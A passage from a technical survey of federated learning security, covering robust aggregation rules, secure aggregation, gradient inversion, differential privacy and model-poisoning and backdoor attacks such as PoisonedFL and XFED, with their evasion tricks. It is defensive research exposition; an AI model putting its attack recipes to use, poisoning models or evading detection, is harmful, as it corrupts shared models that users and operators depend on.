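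*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced the Min-Max attack, which keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attack therefore has more room when clients' data is non-IID. The paper's attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. The paper also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie farthest along it. DnC was 2.5 to 12 times as resilient as earlier rules in the paper's tests, but it can also remove updates from honest clients with unusual data.

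### Comparing updates with trusted data

The impossibility argument assumes that the server knows nothing except what clients send. *FLTrust* (2020) gives it more information, in the form of a small clean "root" dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to produce its own update $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust score:

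$$g=\frac{\sum_k c_k\,\dfrac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_k=\max(0,\cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)).$$

FLTrust does not require most clients to be honest, because the server does not rely on what the majority sends. In tests on six datasets, it withstood a large fraction of malicious clients, including ones that adapted their attacks to it, and its models were as good as those FedAvg trained without an attack.

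The operator has to find root data that resembles what honest clients hold. A company could pay volunteers for typing samples or label some photographs itself. But federated learning is most useful where representative data is hard to collect, as with private messages. In a group of hospitals, the coordinator may have no patient records. One hospital could supply them, but the coordinator would then judge the other hospitals' updates against that hospital's patient data.

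If the root data is unrepresentative, the aggregation rule can exclude honest clients entirely. In the two-client example of the previous section, the clients' best values were 6 and 11 and the best shared value was 10. If the server's data resembled the first client's, the second client's update would point in the opposite direction to the server's and get no weight, and the model would settle at 6.

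*FedIDM* (2026) judges updates using condensed data, a small artificial dataset that stands in for a larger one. One stage corrects wrong labels and produces trustworthy condensed data. When the researchers removed this stage, polluted data made the server misjudge updates, and an adaptive attack succeeded. Even the full method became less accurate as clients' data grew less alike.

### The cost when nobody attacks

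A robust rule's drawbacks apply in every round, including the great majority in which there may be no attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, non-IID data and no attack. The last column of the table shows how the server's computation grows with the number of parameters $d$ and the cohort size $m$.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Server's work |
|---|---|---|
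| Average | 86.6 | $d$ |
| Norm clipping | 86.6 | $d$ |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | $dm\log m$ |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | $dm^2$ |
| DnC | 86.1 | $d$ |
| Geometric median | 84.6 | $dm^2$ |
| Median | 84.2 | $dm\log m$ |
| Bulyan | 81.1 | $dm^2$ |
| Krum | 46.9 | $dm^2$ |

Krum loses almost 40 points because it uses only one client's update per round, and clients in this test averaged only about 50 photographs each. Multi-Krum recovers nearly all of those points by averaging several clients' updates. The median loses 2.4 points here but lost 18 in Karimireddy and colleagues' test with rare digits, so operators cannot assume that a rule will lose the same number of points on their own data.

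Krum's computing load comes from comparing every pair of updates. A cohort of 50 has a manageable 1,225 pairs, but a cohort of 5,000 has 12.5 million. With 1.4 million parameters, the larger cohort requires about 17 trillion squared differences per round. The table's figure for the geometric median looks too high, since each Weiszfeld step needs only one distance per client. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the geometric median's computation as proportional to $m$.

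Newer rules have not removed the difficulty with non-IID data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) introduced Byrd-NAFL, which adds momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) to speed up training. In one non-IID comparison, it had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting. In another, two rival methods failed to converge even without an attack. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (October 2026) still describes robust aggregation as fragile when honest updates naturally vary widely. It recommends testing with different rates of attacker participation and different ways of sampling clients, and reporting results for individual clients as well as overall.

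Malkani's audit in November 2026 tested aggregation rules on hospital data, with every hospital taking a turn as the attacker. For each attack, Malkani also trained a model without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm done by false updates from the harm of losing that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, rules that did not depend on its weight lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data was missing and 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. On heart-disease data, the missing records lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, and the attack changed it by at most 2.6. Comparing the results only with the attack-free model would have counted the losses from missing data as failures of the rules, though no rule could have prevented them.

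The audit also found that unweighted medians, trimmed means and centered clipping reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease federation, this was the Swiss hospital, which held 6% of the training data. In the other two federations, the rules tended to discount larger institutions, so the model benefited less from the biggest datasets.

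## What secure aggregation and differential privacy change

Medians, Krum and FLTrust all require the server to examine each client's update, and anyone who can examine an update can sometimes work out the data behind it. Secure aggregation prevents this by using cryptography to reveal only the sum of the cohort's updates to the server, but this also removes the information that most defences against poisoning rely on. Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one participant. It can therefore limit poisoning too, but only if the server controls the clipping and the noise.

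### What an update gives away

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes a word's parameter only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words the user recently typed.

Other data can be recovered from a gradient with one division. If a neuron in the first layer computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from an input $x$, and $\gamma$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$, then the gradient is $\gamma x$ for the weights and $\gamma$ for the bias. If a client trains on the single example $x=(3,7,2)$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the weight gradient is $(1.5,3.5,1)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back $(3,7,2)$. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage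 from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) gives this formula for any fully connected layer with a non-zero bias gradient. The learning rate scales both gradients equally, so it cancels in the division.

A derivation in *ARES* (2026) shows that when a client trains on a batch, the same division gives only a weighted average of the inputs. More elaborate attacks can still separate the inputs. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed private text from the gradients of modern language models. The reconstructions scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share, even after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001 to the gradients.

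Images can be harder to recover. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested three object detectors, and all three resisted reconstruction when clients trained in the normal mode. Resistance was greater in models closer to those in real products. The risk therefore varies widely between federations, and keyboard text is among the more exposed kinds of data.

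### Adding up masked updates

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total. All arithmetic is modulo some number $R$, which means that values wrap around like the hours on a clock. If $s_{u,v}$ is the number that clients $u$ and $v$ share, client $u$ sends

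$$y_u=x_u+\sum_{v>u}s_{u,v}-\sum_{v<u}s_{v,u}\pmod R.$$

In an example with $R=100$, three clients have updates of 5, 12 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 75, and clients 2 and 3 on 18.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 +75 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | −40 +18 | 90 |
| 3 | 7 | −75 −18 | 14 |

The server adds 20, 90 and 14 to get 124, which wraps around to 24, the correct sum. It learns nothing from the individual values, because with random masks client 1 was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its update. Real updates have many entries, some negative or fractional, so clients clip, shift and round them to whole numbers and then mask every entry. Each pair of clients only has to agree on a short seed, from which both generate the same long list of masks.

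Suppose client 3 loses its connection after the clients have agreed on masks. The server has the masked updates from clients 1 and 2, 20 and 90, which add up to 10 after wrapping around at 100, but the real sum of the two updates is 17. The masks 75 and 18 are still in the total because client 3 never sent the value that would have cancelled them. To allow for this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any group above a set size can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing from its pieces. Clients 1 and 2 send the server their pieces of client 3's key. The server uses them to recover the two masks, subtracts their sum, 93, from 10, and gets −83, which wraps around to 17.

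This repair can expose client 3's update if the client was only slow. If its 14 arrives after the server has recovered its masks, the server can add back the 93 and read the update, 7. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and gives out pieces of that too. The other clients help the server remove the private mask of a client that finished, or the shared masks of one that dropped out. Honest clients never hand over both kinds of piece for the same client, so the update in a late message stays hidden.

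With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters of 16 bits each, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. A year later, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) proved that an extended version protects updates even from a server that doesn't follow the protocol. This version needs an extra round of messages and a registry of clients' identity keys. Without the registry, the server could invent every member of a cohort except one real client, then subtract the invented members' updates from the total to recover that client's update.

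### Why the server can no longer filter

The previous section's seven clients sent 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 1,000. Under secure aggregation the server would see only their sum, 1,024. It could not find the median, measure the distances that Krum needs, compare each update with FLTrust's reference, or clip large updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any parameters. The server could discard a round with an absurd total, but it would lose six honest updates and would not know which client to exclude from the next round.

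Secure aggregation also prevents the server from limiting the number of examples a client claims. Each client multiplies its update by its example count before masking it, and the server sees only the total count. Weighting all clients equally avoids this problem, since the server can still count the clients.

In principle, clients and server could compute a median or Krum under encryption with general-purpose cryptography, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the overhead prohibitive. Checks require much less overhead if clients split their updates between several servers that do not share what they receive. However, based on conversations with companies that use federated learning, Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

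### Proving that a hidden update is short

RoFL keeps the single server and only enforces a limit on each update's size. Every client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

For each parameter $w$ of its update, a client draws a mask $r$ and sends the pair $(g^w h^r,\ g^r)$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to its exponent. This pair is a commitment. It hides $w$, but the client cannot later claim to have sent a different value. When the server multiplies the first parts from all clients, the exponents add up:

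$$\prod_k g^{w_k}h^{r_k}=g^{\sum_k w_k}\,h^{\sum_k r_k}.$$

The server learns the sum of the masks through the usual unmasking step, removes the factor with $h$, and finds $\sum_k w_k$ by searching, which is feasible because the sum is fairly small. The second part of each pair lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. The original protocol had no such check, so a client could spoil the total by using inconsistent masks. With RoFL, a client that tries this can still force the server to abandon the round and start again with other clients.

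RoFL can bound either each parameter separately or the length of the whole update. To show that the length is less than $S$, the client commits to the square of every parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than $S^2$. The client must also prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around at $R$. With $R=100$, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0 and would satisfy any bound.

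The server still has to choose the bound $S$ without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues have clients report the lengths of their updates, which reveals little about the data, and set the bound to 1.5 times the median. If fewer than half the clients lie, the median stays within the range of honest lengths. The bound also shrinks as honest updates get shorter during training, whereas a fixed bound would give attackers more relative influence in later rounds.

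Lycklama and colleagues tested such bounds in a federation of 3,383 clients that classified handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to plant a backdoor that made the model classify 7s as 1s. When at most two of the 30 clients in every round were compromised (6.6%), the backdoor almost never worked. With eight (26.7%), it worked more than half the time. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40 clients per round, the attack's success rate stayed low with two compromised clients and passed 50% with 20. An attacker would need to control about 27% of all clients to average eight of the 30 in each round, which is unrealistic for a large federation of phones.

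The bound also removed most of the advantage of controlling a client's software, as data poisoning reached at least 60% of model poisoning's backdoor accuracy. Rare inputs were still a weakness, as in the earlier tests by Wang and colleagues. With one compromised client in every round, a backdoor on European-style 7s reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds, and one on Southwest Airlines planes reached it after 500 rounds. The same client achieved less than 10% on ordinary 7s or green cars. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to ordinary images made them about as easy to attack as rare ones, so the attacker does not have to find naturally rare inputs. But an attacker who appeared in only one round failed even with rare inputs.

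These proofs require far more computation than the masking does. For an update with 262,000 parameters, proving the update's length took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one, and the client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. The server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs. Computation and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters would need an upload of about 400 MB and, on the slower machine, about 46 minutes of computing per round.

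Checking a random sample of parameters is much faster. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so a cheating client cannot adjust the parameters that the server will check. If 0.5% of an update's parameters break the limit and the server checks $c$ of them, the probability that it misses every violation is about $0.995^c$. Checking 3,700 parameters brings this below one in 100 million. Sampling works only for limits on individual parameters, because a single oversized parameter, which a sample can miss, can make the sum of squares wrap around. Lycklama and colleagues sped up the proof of length by compressing the updates instead. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters and 48 clients. The researchers estimated the times of the two full checks from shorter runs.

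| What the server checks | Accuracy | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 0.86 | 21 |
| Length of the update | 0.85 | 2,250 |
| Length of a compressed update | 0.82 | 208 |
| Every parameter | 0.85 | 2,216 |
| A random sample of parameters | 0.85 | 131 |

Checking a sample adds proportionally less time to a round when training itself is slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, it lengthened a round by about a quarter, from 881 to 1,114 seconds, although clients still uploaded about 25 times as much data.

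### Trusted hardware and small groups

A server could also filter updates inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Clients would first use remote attestation to check that the hardware runs the published program, then send it their encrypted updates. The program could run Krum, FLTrust or any other rule with little extra computation and release only the result. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested such hardware in 2016 for a smaller job, exchanging keys at the start of their protocol. But clients have to trust the chip's maker and the program, and a flaw in the chip or the program could expose every update at once.

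Aggregation in small groups needs no special hardware. The server groups clients as in the bucketing of the previous section but runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees only the group averages. Larger groups hide each update better but are more likely to include a compromised client, which corrupts the whole group's average. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is compromised, a group of $g$ contains at least one with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^g$. The median of the group averages fails once half of them are corrupted, which happens on average when $\alpha=1-0.5^{1/g}$.

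| Clients per group | Groups spoiled if 1% of clients are compromised | Share of compromised clients that spoils half the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 13% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 1.4% |

Groups of ten would be reasonably safe if 0.01% of phones were compromised, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They would be much less safe if an attacker could register fake clients. Fake clients would also make the protocol less private, because a server working with nine fake members of a group could subtract their updates from the group's total and read the tenth member's update.

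### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the sum itself, and the model trained from it, can still reveal something about one person. Differential privacy limits this. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one participant's data, and any set $A$ of possible models,

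$$P[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in A]+\delta .$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. The "participant" can be a whole client or a single record. A guarantee for single records gives much weaker protection to a client that holds thousands of them.

In central differential privacy, the server clips every update to length $S$ and adds random noise once, to the sum. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before uploading, so the privacy guarantee holds even against the server. If the noise added each time has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both versions, the noise in the average of $m$ updates has standard deviation $\sigma/m$ in the central version and $\sigma/\sqrt m$ in the local one, where the clients' independent noise partly cancels. With 10,000 clients, the local version is 100 times as noisy. Lycklama and colleagues consider local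 differential privacy impractical in many situations for this reason.

Central differential privacy limits poisoning by clipping each client's update to norm $S$ and adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the sum. Replacing one honest update with a malicious one shifts the sum by at most $2S$. If $\sigma=10S$, that is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the noisy sum has almost the same distribution with or without the attacker. The noise doesn't grow with the number of attackers, so ten can shift the sum by up to two standard deviations and 50 by up to ten.

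The definition turns this into a guarantee. Let $A$ be the set of models that contain some backdoor, and let $p_j$ be the probability of ending up with one when the attacker controls $j$ clients. Each additional compromised client changes one participant's contribution, so $p_j\le e^\varepsilon p_{j-1}+\delta$. Applying this $k$ times gives

$$p_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

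Suppose honest training would produce the unwanted behaviour by accident 0.1% of the time and $\delta$ is negligible. The attacker's chance of success is then at most:

| Compromised clients | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.20% | no limit |
| 50 | 15% | no limit |

Here $\varepsilon$ covers the whole training run, and $k$ counts every compromised client that takes part at any point. With $\varepsilon=1$, seven compromised clients are enough to make the guarantee meaningless, although their attack may still fail in practice. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a federation of a million phones has 100 clients, so a formal guarantee against that attacker would need a very small $\varepsilon$ and a lot of noise.

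The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes differential privacy as a defence that works whatever the attacker is trying to achieve, but only against a limited attacker, and the noise can make the model worse. Differential privacy also limits how much each honest client can change the model. A person with unusual handwriting, for example, has little effect on it, so the model learns less about rare cases.

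Under secure aggregation, the server can still add noise to the sum, but clients must do the clipping. Honest clients keep their privacy because they clip their own updates, but a compromised client can skip the clipping and send an update of any length, so clipping no longer limits poisoning. An operator who wants both privacy and a limit on poisoning therefore needs a way to enforce the clipping bound, such as RoFL's proofs.

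### Noise as cover for an attack

Noise that clients add themselves can help an attacker. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every one. The noise in each update then has a length of about 10, and two honest updates are at least about 14.1 apart. A malicious change of length 3 increases that distance only to about 14.5, which is hard to detect with a rule like Krum. The noise also weakens norm clipping. If honest updates had a length of 1 before the noise, the server must raise its bound from about 1 to about 10 to let them through unclipped, and a compromised client that adds no noise can then send a malicious update of length about 10.

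Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested this with noise that protected single records and six defences that inspect updates. The defences often failed to detect the backdoor when the attackers added the required noise, but leaving the noise out made the backdoor stronger and easier to detect. Li and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids this trade-off. The compromised clients coordinate their noise so that it hides each malicious update but cancels in the average, much as the masks in secure aggregation do. Across four image and text datasets, the backdoor worked on 90.3% of trigger inputs on average, and every countermeasure they tried reduced either accuracy or privacy. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, also concluded that noise added for privacy can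 give attackers a new way to poison the model.

These attacks do not contradict the guarantee in the table above, because it assumes that the server clips whole updates and adds the noise itself, which a compromised client cannot prevent. Li and colleagues' first experiments also used many attackers, six of the 30 clients in every round. But the results undermine the idea that an operator can combine local noise with outlier filtering and get the full benefit of both.

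## How much risk deployed systems run

Every defence described so far reduces accuracy, adds computing time or weakens privacy. Whether it is worth using depends largely on what share of clients an attacker can realistically control. Published experiments use values from 0.01% to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that the true share is so small that simple defences are enough. Other researchers reply that fake clients or malware could make it much larger.

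### The case that the danger is overstated

Papers on attacks have assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who breaks into the software. For Gboard, that is still 1 million and 100,000 phones respectively. These limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists.

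To control the software on 100,000 phones, an attacker could buy phones at about \$25 each and remove their protections, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or put malicious code into a popular app. They would then have to evade antivirus tools and Android's integrity checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with this much access could earn money more directly from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server.

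This argument applies best to attackers who want money. It is weaker for attackers who want to degrade the model, such as a company sabotaging a competitor's service, which the paper mentions.

The paper considers eight combinations of what an attacker can change, see and do during training, and treats two as realistic. In one, the attacker prepares false data before training starts and never sees the model. In the other, the attacker controls the software on their clients, sees the global model whenever the server picks one of them, and adapts the attack as training continues.

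Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated both attackers on three datasets: FEMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits; CIFAR-10 photographs; and Purchase, in which a model sorts shoppers into 100 groups by what they bought. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
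| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's introduction and results section give conflicting figures for FEMNIST. The introduction implies losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, while the results section reports losses of about 5 and 2.

The paper also does not explain how its simulations represented such small shares. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the clients is three or four, but on Purchase it is half a client and on CIFAR-10 a tenth of one. Rounding up to one client would make the CIFAR-10 attacker ten times as common as the table indicates. The simulations may instead have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%, which would put an attacker in about one CIFAR-10 round in 400.

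A bigger problem is that each score is the best accuracy reached in any round. The model poisoner ruins an averaged model the first time the server picks one of their clients. On FEMNIST, the chance of the server picking one within the 500 rounds is about 92%, so most runs would end with a useless model. The paper's claim that plain averaging converges with high accuracy therefore holds only if the operator notices the collapse and restores an earlier version of the model.

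The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack within the realistic limits reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of clients compromised, most losses stayed below one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a much longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of clients, ten times the share they consider realistic, poisoned the model directly. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while the model trained with clipping lost less than five points.

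Limiting the number of examples per client also worked well against data poisoning. The figures in the table come from attackers who trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples per client, while an honest client had about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. A phone could not process that many in one round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum. Below that limit, data poisoning did almost no damage on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, even under plain averaging with 1% of clients compromised.

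For federations of organisations, the paper tests only data poisoning. In its example, 50 institutions train on data from their customers, and a small share of the customers supply false data. The attack had no noticeable effect, whether the false data was spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The paper dismisses model poisoning because an attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time, or the institution itself would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. These obstacles make an attack unlikely but do not limit the damage if one happens, since a single compromised hospital in a federation of six is 17% of the federation.

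### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in March 2026, using 100 clients, of which the attacker controlled between 1% and 10%. The server picked 10 clients at random each round and used plain averaging with no defence. Clients differed in their data, computing speed and connections, so some trained less and some failed to report. The researchers averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training so that one that worked only briefly would not score well.

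When clients were alike and reliable, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. With more varied clients, the results depended much more on the dataset. On hospital discharge records, a backdoor on rare inputs stayed effective, but model replacement, Neurotoxin and a backdoor with its mark split among clients did not. On shopping records, the split-mark backdoor worked well at one share of compromised clients, but the model's normal accuracy also collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and news articles.

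Controlling more clients did not reliably help the attacker. The attack's success sometimes fell as the share of compromised clients rose, and it often varied considerably from round to round. Reporting only the final round could therefore make the same attack look either highly effective or useless.

The study doesn't show how much of this instability comes from random selection. Chen and colleagues give it as one reason, but the two sets of conditions they list differ only in how varied the clients' data, devices and connections are. The poor results for model replacement are also hard to interpret, because that attack depends on scaling up an update, which the researchers say their realistic attackers do not do.

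The study's conditions still favor the attacker in one respect. With 100 clients, the smallest possible attacker controls 1% of them and takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the FEMNIST clients would take part in only two or three rounds. The study therefore provides little evidence about a federation of millions of phones. It also omits the results for untargeted attacks, which the researchers considered incomplete.

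Dao and colleagues also found that several popular attacks and defences did worse in their benchmark than earlier papers had reported. They recommend a low server learning rate, so that no single round moves the model far, and a large pool of clients from which the server picks only a small share. Large phone federations already have such a pool.

### Fake clients that keep pushing the same way

The opposing case assumes that attackers can get clients more cheaply. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) assume that an attacker runs fake phones in Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer. The attacker has no real users' data, sees no updates from honest clients and does not know which defence the server uses.

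They noticed that earlier untargeted attacks partly undid their own work. In a test on handwritten digits, one earlier attack reversed the direction of more than 35% of the entries in its malicious updates from each round to the next, so a push in one round often cancelled a push in the previous one. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by choosing a random direction at the start and keeping to it. A fake client's update in round $t$ is

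$$\Delta^t=\lambda^t\,(v^t\odot s),$$

where $s$ contains a random +1 or −1 for each parameter and never changes, $v^t$ sets the relative sizes of the entries, $\lambda^t$ sets the overall length, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The direction does not have to be chosen carefully, because a model that moves far enough in almost any random direction ends up guessing.

To look like honest clients, the fake ones estimate the sizes of honest updates from the last change in the global model, after subtracting their own contribution. They set $\lambda^t$ to a multiple of that change's length, starting at eight. They then check whether the global model has moved in their direction over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 of the signs should match $s$ by chance if the attack has no effect. About 501,200 matches would be strong evidence that some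 malicious updates are getting through. If there are too few matches, the clients treat this as a sign that the server is filtering them out and reduce the multiple by 30%, but never below 0.5.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and a server that picked 10% of them per round. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. With norm clipping, the error rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 35% to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With only 60 fake clients, the attack still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME, which combines filtering, clipping and noise.

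The difference in attacker size can explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that clipping is enough. If clients have equal weights and the clipping bound is $S$, the 240 fake clients, which are a sixth of the federation, can move the model by up to $S/6$ in an average round. Their total effect is largest when they push in the same direction every round, reaching about $167S$ over 1,000 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the clients can move the model by at most $0.1S$ over the same period.

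A server could look for clients whose updates always have the same signs. Xie and colleagues tried this, and the attacker avoided detection by randomly reversing about 8% of the signs in each update. The server would also have to recognise clients from one round to the next, which servers in phone federations generally can't do.

### Malware that needs no coordination

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) addresses a different part of the cost argument, the need for compromised clients to coordinate. Most attacks on robust aggregation rules require these clients to exchange information and agree on an update, which means running a command server that investigators could find and shut down. In XFED, each infected phone works alone. It trains normally, then shifts the result in a harmful direction, using past changes in the global model to estimate the largest shift that won't stand out.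 All the phones carry the same malware, so their updates are harmful in similar ways.

Most of the experiments used a small federation with 20% of the clients compromised. A larger simulation had 50,000 clients, with 500 selected per round. In that simulation, XFED did more damage than rival attacks in almost all cases, except when the server used FLTrust. But at the default share of 20%, the attacker would control 10,000 clients and have about 100 in every round.

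Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that plain averaging is safe enough in practice. Their experiments show that averaging and many robust rules fail against a large attacker, but they do not test the 0.01% share that the conclusion assumes. Even with malware that works alone, an attacker still has to infect the phones, get past their integrity checks and update the malware when the training software changes.

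The study also compares XFED with PoisonedFL, and its results for PoisonedFL are very different from those in the original PoisonedFL paper. Both papers used the MNIST digits, with a nominal 20% of clients malicious. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, tested by Mouri and colleagues | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
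| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |

The two papers used different networks, and Xie and colleagues gave clients less similar data. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the way each team set up the attack. Because the loss shrank from 85 points in one team's simulation to 7 in the other's, these results are a poor basis for predicting what would happen to a real keyboard.

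Mouri and colleagues found FLTrust the most reliable defence and recommend it to operators who can collect a small set of trusted examples. FLTrust depends heavily on those examples. On the Purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when they made the trusted examples less balanced across classes. For operators without trusted data, they suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

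### What a client costs

Much of the disagreement is about how much a client costs the attacker. Controlling a given percentage of clients costs more in a larger federation. The table assumes \$25 per phone, as in the botnet argument, and counts the attacker's phones as a share of the genuine ones. It leaves out the cost of breaking into the phones and running them.

| Genuine clients | Cost of 0.01% | Cost of 1% | Cost of 20% |
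|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | \$25 | \$2,500 | \$50,000 |
| 1 million | \$2,500 | \$250,000 | \$5 million |
| 1 billion | \$2.5 million | \$250 million | \$5 billion |

Compromising 20% of Gboard's clients is unrealistic, and even 1% would be extremely expensive. For an app with 10,000 users, 1% is 100 cheap phones, and a single phone reaches the 0.01% limit. The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose are reasonable for very large services, but the researchers also apply them to federations with as few as a thousand clients, where the limits mean little.

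Emulators would reduce these costs to almost nothing, because one computer can imitate many phones. Xie and colleagues mention Google's keyboard as an example of a system an attacker could join this way, but their experiments start with the fake clients already in the system. Google's system checks that phones and apps are genuine, so an attacker would first have to defeat that check. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can limit attacks with fake clients, which is one reason they turned to malware on real phones.

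### Small losses and hidden ones

The two sides also judge damage differently. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an unnoticed loss of 3 to 7 points damaging to a service. Yet they call plain averaging highly robust when accuracy on FEMNIST falls by between 2 and 10 points, which is a serious loss by their own standard.

With clipping, the attack lowers accuracy by less than one point, which makes their conclusion much easier to accept. In their test with no attack, using the median or Krum lowered accuracy by more than that. Switching to one of those rules could therefore do more harm than the attack in a very large federation facing a small untargeted attacker.

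The reassuring results of Shejwalkar and colleagues do not extend to backdoors, and average accuracy is a poor measure of them. If the trigger appears in one sentence out of 100,000, a backdoor that works every time lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that simple false labels can plant a backdoor in a federation with advanced defences, although the same method has no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended one.

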